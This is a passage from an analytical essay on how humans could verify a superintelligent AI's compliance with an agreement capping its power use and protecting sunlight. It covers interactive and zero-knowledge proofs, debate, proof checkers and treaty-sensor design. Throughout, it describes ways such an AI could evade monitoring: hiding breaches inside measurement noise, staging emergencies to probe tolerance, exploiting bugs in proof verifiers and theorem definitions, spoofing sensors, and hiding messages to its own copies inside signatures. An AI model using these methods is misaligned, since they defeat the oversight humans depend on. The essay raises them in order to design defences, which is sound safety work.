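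If the AI could also predict each month's measurement error, it could remove exactly the amount by which the instruments were about to overstate the stock. With the same errors, it would take an average of about 0.8 kilograms a month, or 9.6 a year. No month would look worse than it would have without the theft, but the monthly discrepancies would still add up to a growing loss, because the AI would be removing the apparent gains that normally offset the apparent losses.

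An AI could hide small breaches more effectively by changing the measurement errors than by predicting them. Doubling the errors' standard deviation, σ, halves the signal relative to the noise, and a constant bias can cancel the signal completely. An AI that helped maintain the instruments might introduce either change and attribute it to ordinary wear.

The AI could also study how much humans will tolerate. *Salami Tactics* finds that small seizures are most attractive when retaliation would be burdensome, the change is hard to reverse, the seizure takes little effort, the victim does not fear further losses, and more gains are available. An AI that ran hospitals and power grids could influence all five conditions. For example, it might exceed the power cap by 1 megawatt to supply a hospital during a heatwave, and use the response to judge how much more it could take. But a long series of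 convenient emergencies would start to look deliberate, and even a failed test would give humans reason to watch more closely.

### Limits that keep count

A *fixed baseline* makes small changes count towards the same limit. Suppose the sunlight term compared each year's average with the previous year's and allowed a drop of 0.2%. The AI could then dim the sunlight by 0.19% every year without breaching the term, for a loss of about 1.9% after ten years and 9% after fifty. With a fixed baseline of 1,361 watts per square metre, the same dimming would breach the term in the second year. The parties would still have to adjust the baseline for new instruments, and each adjustment would give the AI a chance to argue for a lower one.

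*Cumulative limits* prevent the AI from using the whole tolerance all the time. With a cap of 100 megawatts and an alarm at 105, the AI could draw 104.9 megawatts all year, enough extra power for about 4,000 H100 chips. A separate limit on yearly energy use would make this much harder. If each hour's reading had an independent error of 5%, the error in the yearly average would be only about 0.05%. A meter that always read 5% too low would still hide the excess, so inspectors would need several meters of different designs.

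*Automatic responses* remove the need to decide whether each small breach is worth a fight. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a game in which one side claims a share of something and the other sees the claim only through a noisy signal. When the game is repeated and both sides see a sufficiently informative signal, responding whenever the signal crosses a clear line can deter excessive claims. If only the responder sees the signal, deterrence may be impossible, because the responder can ignore a crossing without the other side knowing. This is a reason to publish the monitoring readings, even though that would help the AI plan around them.

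Wolitzky also finds that if rejecting a claim leads to permanent conflict, the chance of conflict approaches 100% over time, since noise eventually triggers a rejection. Automatic responses to small breaches should therefore be reversible. For example, an alarm might lower the power cap by 5 megawatts for three months, which would be tolerable if the alarm turned out to be false.

Schelling suggests making responses somewhat unpredictable. A country that cannot respond to every minor breach may still discourage them by occasionally reacting more strongly than it needs to. Doing the same with an AI would make it less certain how much it could get away with, but overreacting to an honest mistake could damage an agreement that was working.

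*Permissions that expire* put the burden of securing renewal on the stronger party. The AI's power cap could fall from 100 megawatts to 10 every January unless governments voted to renew it. Humans who were worried about a pattern could then decline to renew, instead of having to prove a breach and organise a response. The protections for humans, such as the sunlight term, would not expire. This only works if humans can cut the power, and renewal could become a formality once they depended on the AI. Of these remedies, fixed baselines and cumulative limits seem the most dependable for sunlight and power, because they rely least on anyone's willingness to confront the AI.

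### Losing influence without a breach

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people have less power to make them. Losses of influence in one area can also speed up losses in another, as when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence the law.

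All of this could happen while the AI kept every term of the example agreement. A hospital might let the AI schedule operations, then choose treatments, then set the budget, and each step might improve care. The change would not exceed any cumulative limit, since the agreement does not limit how many decisions humans hand over.

There is good reason to doubt that this outcome is inevitable, because people would have to keep choosing it. Pensioners keep their votes and property after they stop working, and people with capable AI advisers could see the decline coming and pass laws to prevent it. However, any country that held back might lose out to its competitors. The advice would also help only if people could trust it, and the most capable adviser might be the AI whose compliance was in question.

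Humans could still track the decline against fixed baselines, using measures such as the share of national income that goes to human workers or the share of public decisions that officials can reverse without the AI's help. The agreement could require the parties to renegotiate if these figures fell too far, even though the fall would not be a breach.

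## Checking a stronger party's claims by interactive proof

A weak verifier can check many of an AI's claims about mathematics or computation without trusting the AI, although humans still need instruments and inspections to learn what it has done. For example, a verifier can detect a false factorisation by multiplying the factors. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have found ways to check much harder claims by asking the party making them questions that it cannot predict.

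Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier has an ordinary computer and can make random choices. The proof must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. It must also be *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a very small probability. The method suits this problem because the AI is the prover, and soundness holds however clever or dishonest the prover is.

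### A test that intelligence cannot beat

Two networks of dots joined by lines are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. An AI can prove that two networks are isomorphic by showing which dot matches which. Proving that they are not seems much harder, since two networks of 50 dots have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible matchings.

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a simple procedure in 1986. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the AI which network the result came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough AI can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, so the AI can only guess and is right half the time. A false claim that they differ survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and 40 rounds with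 probability of about one in a trillion.

Passing twenty rounds here is much stronger evidence than passing twenty of the compliance checks described earlier, because the verifier tosses a new coin each round and a false claim fails half the rounds on average. But the rounds test only one statement about two networks, and the AI could prove that statement honestly while breaking every term of the agreement.

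The results of the coin tosses also have to stay secret from the AI. If it learned one result in ten, a false claim would pass 20 rounds about once in 156,000 attempts. If it learned every result, a false claim would always pass.

### Checking a sum with too many terms to add

Suppose the AI designs a power supply with 100 switches and claims that no setting of them lets electricity bypass the circuit breaker. The switches have 2¹⁰⁰ settings (about 10³⁰), far too many for humans to try. Humans can check such a claim in 100 rounds with the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990.

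The verifier first writes a polynomial, an expression built from additions and multiplications, that equals 1 for any setting that allows a bypass and 0 for any other. The AI's claim that no setting allows a bypass then means that the polynomial's values over all the settings add up to zero.

It is easier to follow with two variables. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy* + 3*y*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the true total is 11. Suppose the AI claims the total is 12.

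1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* alone, with the two values of *y* already added together. The true formula is 5*x* + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The AI has to send a false one, such as 4*x* + 4, whose values add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 10. The AI's formula gives 44, so the AI now has to defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 44. The true figure is 53.
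3. The AI has to send another false formula, this time in *y*, such as 20 + 4*y*.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7. The AI's formula gives 48. The verifier works out *g*(10, 7) itself, gets 111 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random number has at most one chance in 101 of landing where the false formula gives the right value. The lie succeeds at most about 2% of the time. Real protocols draw from a much larger range and work with remainders after division by a large prime. If the formulas contain no power above the tenth and the range has more than 10³⁸ numbers, a false claim about the 100 switches passes with a probability below 100 × 10 ÷ 10³⁸, which is one in 10³⁵.

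Checking this way takes little computation, but the AI still has to work out the true formulas. Trying every setting, at one operation each, would take a 100-megawatt data centre full of H100 chips nearly 500 years. An honest AI would need a faster method, and there may not be one. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published GKR, a protocol that applies the sum-check idea to ordinary computations and keeps the prover's extra work modest, as long as the computation can run largely in parallel.

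### How far interactive proofs reach

NP is the class of problems whose solutions have written proofs that a verifier can check in a reasonable time. Interactive proofs cover a larger class, called IP. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. A typical example is working out who wins a large board game under perfect play, provided that the game cannot go on too long. A laptop could check an AI's interactive proof that the first player can force a win, even though no laptop could search all the possible games.

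Two provers can convince a verifier of even more if they cannot communicate while it questions them. The verifier asks them about overlapping parts of one long proof, without telling either what the other was asked, and compares their answers, as police do when they interview suspects separately. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1991 that this works for every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The method remains sound even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so they could be two copies of the same AI.

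However, humans would have to physically prevent the copies from communicating, and a superintelligence might find a channel that nobody had thought to block. The single-prover protocols therefore seem more useful here, even though they cover fewer problems.

### Proving something without revealing it

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also defined *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof meets this standard if the verifier could have produced the whole conversation without the prover. In the network example, a verifier that follows the rules already knows the result of its own coin toss, so the AI's correct answer gives it no information beyond the fact that the networks differ.

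A zero-knowledge proof would let an AI show that a computation followed the agreed rules without disclosing its code. Researchers have applied the same principle to inspecting nuclear warheads without learning their design. The drawback is that humans cannot look for anything odd in what the proof hides.

In 2026, Google researchers wanted to prove the efficiency of a quantum circuit they had designed for breaking a common kind of encryption, without publishing the circuit. They wrote a program that tested it on 9,024 random inputs, counted the resources it used and generated a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Google's proofs gave counts of 2.1 million or more for the most resource-intensive type of operation. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a better result two weeks later. Its circuit used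 about 6 million of these operations, but its proof gave the count as zero, and Google's original verifier accepted it.

The cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had run and produced that output, but the program had bugs that could make it undercount a circuit designed to exploit them. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims were unaffected. A superintelligence asked to prove its compliance through a human-written program could exploit bugs in the same way, and it would probably be better at finding them.

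AI can also find such bugs for the defenders. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found a flaw in a code library for OpenVM, another system of this type. The flaw would have let a dishonest prover pass off false equations as true. People at their company confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. Two earlier AI models had scanned the same code before newer versions did, so a clean scan by one model is weak evidence about what a stronger one could find.

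### Proofs and arguments

Many systems called zero-knowledge proofs are, strictly speaking, *arguments*. A proof is sound against any prover, while an argument is sound only against a prover that cannot break certain cryptography, usually because doing so would take too much computing. Arguments are popular because they can be very short and anyone can check one later without questioning the prover.

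Designers often use the *Fiat–Shamir transformation* so that the verifier doesn't have to ask questions. The prover runs everything it has sent so far through a hash function, which scrambles data into an unpredictable-looking number, and treats the output as the verifier's random challenge. *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (2024) points out that a dishonest prover can then go back and try for a more convenient challenge. An error probability of one in a million is fine when a human asks the questions, since the AI gets one attempt and a failure exposes the lie. An AI that generates its own challenges can make a million attempts in private and send only the one that works. Designers therefore aim for error probabilities around 1 in 2¹²⁸. A prover that could make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts would then have about a 1 in 268 million chance of succeeding.

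That calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a random source, an assumption that can fail. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness for a use of GKR with truly random challenges, but does not cover the Fiat–Shamir version. It cites a result by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov that, for every choice of hash function, there is a computation for which the Fiat–Shamir version accepts a false statement. *Quantum Attacks on Classical Proof Systems* (2014) constructs a theoretical setting in which a Fiat–Shamir argument is secure against ordinary computers but fails completely against quantum ones.

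Proof systems have had problems in practice too. *Exploiting Vulnerable Implementations of ZK-based Cryptographic Schemes Used in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues, 2025) lists a flaw that would have allowed counterfeiting of the cryptocurrency Zcash, and several attacks on faulty versions of Fiat–Shamir. According to Brave New Coin's *ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*, mathematicians disproved conjectures that several hash-based systems relied on, which lowered those systems' security.

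### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always been present in the underlying mathematics. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and say they do not affect the American government's newer standards, which it chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

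Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported that a Claude model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improved an attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) had warned that public-key encryption depends on mathematical assumptions that AI might break.

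A day after the joint statement, two researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warned people to stop trusting BN254, an elliptic curve on which many short zero-knowledge arguments rely. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that today's computers are enough to attack it. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), a single forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from and held about $444 million. Nobody can patch its code, so the researchers advised users to withdraw their funds. They did not report an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether BN254 is among the weaknesses they found.

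For an agreement with a superintelligence, the particular algorithm matters less than the fact that the weaknesses existed for as long as people had relied on the cryptography. Anyone who found them first could have exploited them in secret, because a forged argument looks exactly like a valid one. Humans who accepted an argument from the AI would be assuming that it had not found a weakness they had missed, and they have little reason to assume that about a superintelligence.

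Newer cryptography reduces this risk without removing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Anthropic on a separate set of results about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. The results pose no practical threat, but they lowered the company's long-term confidence in the structured lattices that both standards use and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people gain confidence in cryptography when it withstands scrutiny, and that AI can improve this scrutiny. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is sound for people defending themselves against other people with similar tools. It is weaker when the attacker is a far better mathematician than everyone doing the scrutinising. The cryptographer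 Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is optimistic about AI's effect on the field, except if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

Humans could avoid the problem by using true interactive proofs wherever they can. The sum-check protocol needs no cryptography, and its random numbers don't have to be secret once the AI has committed to its previous answer. Officials from several countries could roll dice in public to choose each challenge. This would take more effort than checking a short file, and people who were not there would have to trust that the dice were fair. These drawbacks seem acceptable for claims that matter to humanity's survival.

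### Proof checkers

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how. The part that does the checking, the *kernel*, is small enough for experts to examine closely.

In 2026, proof checking let people confirm results that AI had found and that few of them could have produced. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It published the proof in October, along with a version for the proof assistant Lean. The same month, its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain logic problems are. Fortnow, one of the inventors of the sum-check protocol,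 reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation also came with a Lean version and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These proofs are the best working example of a weak checker verifying a strong prover's claims. The refutation is also a reason to be cautious about arguments, which rest on similar unproven beliefs about what is hard to compute.

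Proof checkers have bugs too. In 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Rocq, another leading proof assistant, and found seven ways to make it accept a proof of a false theorem. The mathematics behind Rocq was sound, but its kernel implemented it incorrectly. Rocq's developers fixed the bugs. Lean's design allows several independently written checkers, running on different hardware, to examine the same proof, so a false proof has to exploit a flaw in each of them. This protection would disappear if the AI had helped write all the checkers, or if their programmers had all misunderstood the rules in the same way (a common-cause failure).

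A correct checker can still certify a proof of the wrong statement. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that Lean proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that human experts often have to check it. An attack that recovers a secret key is much easier to confirm, because anyone can run it. Some of an AI's claims would likewise be easier to confirm than others, because humans could test them directly.

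Lean's main mathematical library, for instance, defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose a theorem states that the AI's average power, its total energy divided by the hours covered, is under 100 megawatts. The theorem would hold for a report that covered zero hours, however much energy the AI had used. A careful reader would add a condition that the report cover the whole month. But a realistic statement about an AI's computing might rest on hundreds of definitions, and a superintelligence that helped to write them would need only one such gap. Humans would be safer writing the statement themselves and letting the AI supply only the proof, though they could still leave a gap by accident.

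### Debate about claims that nobody can formalise

Nobody knows how to write "the AI does not covertly steer human opinion" as a theorem. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for checking such claims in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and only the winner gets a reward. This gives each AI a reason to point out the other's errors, so the dispute should narrow to one small point that the judge can settle.

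*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that a judge who could settle only NP questions from a written answer could settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate, if both debaters played perfectly. Interactive proofs have the same reach. Perfect play may require an infeasible amount of computation, however. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against an opponent with exponentially more. These protocols apply to questions that humans could settle by a long but manageable process of reasoning.

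These theorems assume that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a case in which it can't, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater presents an argument of 100 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater can tell which, though the honest one may know that the conclusion is false. If the judge checks a single step, that step will probably be correct.

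Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right, and a prover that doesn't know where the mistake is can't tell which estimate it can beat. If the steps are independent, those estimates give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right.

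The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, but only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The 100-step argument would not qualify, because raising each step's probability from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole argument is right from 37% to 90%. It is unclear how many true claims about an AI's conduct have a stable supporting argument.

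The more basic difficulty is that debate needs a real opponent. If the superintelligence supplies both debaters, they may want the same thing, and the one assigned to accuse it could deliberately withhold the strongest argument against it. A weaker AI that humans trusted would have a reason to make the best case it could, but it might not notice what the superintelligence had left out.

### Experiments with weaker judges

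Early experiments were encouraging, though they used models that are now far out of date. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate helped less reliably when the judges had all the information and were merely less capable than the debaters, which is closer to the situation of humans facing a superintelligence.

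Later work varied the gap in ability between the two sides and what the judges already believed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games in which one tries to oversee another. From the results, they calculated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a player with that advantage should win about ten games out of eleven. Even with a chain of overseers of increasing strength, the success rate was 51.7% in debate and at most 13.5% in the other three games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. The rates fell further as the gap grew, which is discouraging, but nobody knows how many Elo points would separate a superintelligence from humans, and extrapolating from these games would be unwise.

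In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims about it with help from either two debating AIs or a single AI adviser. Compared with the single adviser, debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, 15.2% for judges with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics. Debate seems to have been least helpful to the judges who most needed correcting, which matters for an agreement about human opinion.

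### What the AI could prove about the agreement

Proofs can establish that a computation followed its rules and that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of the world. Suppose the AI sends humans a proof that 720 hourly meter readings add up to less than 72,000 megawatt-hours, the most that the power cap allows in 30 days. The proof could keep the individual readings secret. But if the AI had exceeded the cap by running a second cable around the meter, the proof would still be valid.

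| Term | What a proof could establish | What humans would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | The yearly average follows from the readings | Whether the radiometers are accurate |
| Power cap | The declared programs ran as described, and the meter readings add up to less than the cap | Whether the meters are honest and whether other computers exist |
| No preparations | A particular design has no way around a safeguard | Whether the AI built that design, and what else it built |
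| No steering of opinion | A published rule produced each message | Whether the messages mislead people |

Interactive proofs help least with claims that something does not exist, because a proof about a declared computation cannot rule out another one in a hidden data centre. The AI could offer to prove that its records show no hidden sites, but it keeps those records itself and could have left the sites out.

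Proofs would still save humans a great deal of work. The agreement could require a proof for every declared computation and treat a missing one as a breach. Inspectors would then not have to rerun the AI's calculations and could spend their time inspecting meters, cables and undeclared buildings. The AI would then have the most to gain from falsifying the readings that enter each proof.

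## Evidence that passes through the stronger party

Humans would notice falsified readings only if they could learn the truth some other way. That would often be difficult, because the AI would know far more than they did and might also run the instruments. Philosophers have studied a milder version of this problem, in which ordinary people rely on experts.

### When the expert has a stake in the answer

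Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks how someone can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence for it. Hardwig answers that a person can have good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. A patient who accepts a diagnosis may know nothing about heart disease but a fair amount about the doctor's training. Hardwig calls this *epistemic dependence*, and scientists depend on each other in the same way. One physics paper had 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

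Hardwig concludes that a layman should usually defer to experts, except when the expert is lying or has a stake in the answer. Bad faith matters less among equals, who can detect it by testing each other's arguments. A superintelligence reporting on its own compliance would have an obvious stake in the answer, and no human could test its arguments as an equal. By Hardwig's reasoning, humans could rationally refuse to take its word.

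Humans who distrust evidence that passes through the AI would still have to decide what to believe. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Here, the two experts might be the AI and a human inspector.

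A novice who cannot follow two experts' arguments may still notice that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. A superintelligence could probably answer every objection whether or not it had kept the agreement, so its answers would be evidence only of its intelligence.

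Agreement from other experts helps only if they would be less likely to agree when the claim is false. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts undecided should be 80% sure after one endorsement, and 94% sure after a second from an equally good, independent expert. If the second expert merely repeats the first, the novice should stay at 80%. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence. Agreement from a thousand copies of the AI would add none either.

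*Credentials* come from other experts, but nobody is qualified to examine a superintelligence at the limits of its ability. Even if someone were, the examination would measure its competence rather than its honesty.

*Evidence of bias* is more useful. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Humans would have similar reason to discount the AI's assurances, but doing so would not tell them what had really happened. An admission of a breach would be more believable because it goes against the AI's interest. But a strategic AI might confess to small breaches to make its denials of large ones more convincing.

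Goldman thinks *track records* may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An AI could build an excellent record from such predictions. However, it has no motive to lie about eclipses, and it may be able to permanently hide the truth about its own conduct.

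Most of these tests help a novice judge whether an expert knows the answer. The AI would usually know whether it had complied, but it might not tell the truth.

### One reading, from sunlight to verdict

Even the sunlight term depends on evidence that the AI might alter. Suppose the AI blocks 0.6% of Earth's sunlight for a day, reducing irradiance to about 1,352.8 watts per square metre, below the daily minimum of about 1,354.2. The evidence then has to pass through five steps before officials can declare a breach.

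| Step | What the AI could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Shine a weak light into the radiometer | A radiometer of a different design in another orbit |
| Transmission | Replace the reading on its way to the ground | A digital signature added by the instrument |
| Storage | Rewrite old readings to lower the baseline | Offline copies held by several governments |
| Analysis | Use the wrong distance to the Sun | Separate teams repeating the calculation from raw data |
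| Summary | Report only the monthly average | Officials looking up individual days themselves |

Some of these changes would be very small. If the radiometer's opening is half a square centimetre, replacing the missing sunlight takes about 0.4 milliwatts, less than many laser pointers emit. In the analysis, overstating Earth's distance from the Sun by 0.3% would raise the corrected reading by about 0.6% and hide the breach. Even a correctly calculated monthly average could hide it, since one day's loss lowers that average by only 0.02%.

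Attackers have already falsified evidence in this way. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the American and Israeli computer virus Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's 4,700 uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It replayed recordings of normal readings so that the operators would see nothing wrong.

People can sometimes spot false evidence because it makes no sense. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five would be illogical and treated the report as a false alarm, which satellites later confirmed. But that report came from a malfunction, whereas a superintelligence fabricating evidence would presumably make it plausible.

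Signatures and separate copies protect transmission and storage fairly well. Human teams can repeat the analysis if they still have the skills and don't rely on the AI's software. The sensor is harder to protect, because a signature shows only which instrument produced a reading. *Sound and Sensors* (Fu, 2025) describes attacks that exploit a sensor's physics to make it register "a false, coherent reality". The instrument would then sign the false reading as usual, and every later check would confirm it.

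### Sensors on the other side's territory

Engineers faced this problem when planning how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Each country would place seismometers on the other's territory to record underground explosions. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on how two governments that expected each other to cheat could both trust the data.

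The physical protection was simple. Engineers would seal the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone trying to reach the seismometers would shake them, so the instruments would probably record the tampering.

Sending the data home was more difficult. The monitoring country wanted to be sure that the host (the country under inspection) had not altered it. The host wanted to read every message, in case the instrument was also spying. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains why encryption with one secret key could not satisfy both countries. A host that had the key could forge messages as well as read them. If it received each key only after the message had gone, it would have to let the message out unread. The solution was a cipher with two keys. The instrument kept the encryption key and the host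 received the decryption key, so the host could read messages but not forge them.

A government could also cheat by disowning a genuine message, claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged it. The designers therefore had the instrument generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. To guard against hidden functions, one side would build several devices and let the other take some of them apart. If the builder rigs one of ten devices and the other side dismantles nine at random, the rigged device has a 10% chance of escaping inspection.

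Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes the eventual design, which links authentication channels from each party. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. Simmons calls this a complete technical solution but assumes that any deception involves manipulating the data, so the design would not catch someone who fooled a radiometer by shining a light into it.

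In an agreement with an AI, humans could supply their own signing chip. They would then have to be sure that the AI had not interfered with the factory that made the chip, could not open the chip without being noticed, and could not break its cryptography. The weaknesses found in 2026 make this harder to assume.

### Messages hidden inside signatures

Simmons also found that the authentication itself could carry secret messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to an American plan from 1978. The United States would move 100 Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send a signed message indicating only whether a missile was there. The Soviet Union could then count the missiles without learning where they were.

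The signatures could secretly reveal the silos' locations. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos. In the simplest version of this, a sensor has two encryption keys whose outputs both decrypt to the same message. It uses one key to send a secret 0 and the other to send a secret 1. Either way, the host decrypts the output and finds the message it expected.

Many signature schemes also include a random number, which gives the signer more places to hide a secret. The signer can keep trying random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match a ten-bit secret, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. In two schemes that Simmons analysed, a signed message is three times as long as the original. One third carries the message, one third makes it hard to forge, and the last third can carry a secret as long as the message.

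The United States never used the plan, and Simmons attributes this to its cost. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. It also mentions a reader who doubted the background because SALT II may not have required any cut in Minuteman missiles. Although the exact history is uncertain, the hidden channel itself is not in doubt.

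An AI could use such a channel to communicate with a copy of itself. If it had designed the signing device at a monitored site, it could hide ten bits in the signature on each hourly reading, or about 30 characters of text a day. The humans' own inspection system would carry the message out of the site, and every signature would be valid. Humans could prevent this by using a signature scheme that involves no random choices. But if the AI could influence the readings themselves, it could still hide messages in their last few digits, which normally contain only noise.

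### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Warhead inspection is another case where the host controls what inspectors can see. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) describe the paradox that inspectors must become confident a warhead is genuine while learning nothing else about it. The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a sealed device that measures the warhead's radiation and shows only a green or red light.

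The host must be sure that this device does not leak the warhead's design, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and difficult to authenticate. A superintelligence would probably be better than humans at both building such a device and rigging it.

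Barak and colleagues' alternative never records the secret. It compares the warhead under test with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

1. The host secretly preloads two sets of bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image.
2. The inspectors randomly choose which set to place behind which warhead.
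3. A neutron source shines through both warheads, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

Suppose a genuine warhead lets 3,200 neutrons register in a particular detector, and the target is 5,000. The host preloads that detector with 1,800 counts. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up at about 5,000, whatever the design, so the inspectors learn nothing else. If the host has removed material and 3,600 neutrons get through, the total is 5,400. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is only about 71, so the inspectors would notice the extra 400.

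The host could preload one set to match a fake warhead, but the inspectors might place that set behind the genuine warhead. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. If a fake's chance of passing halved exactly with each round, it would have about a 3% chance of passing all five.

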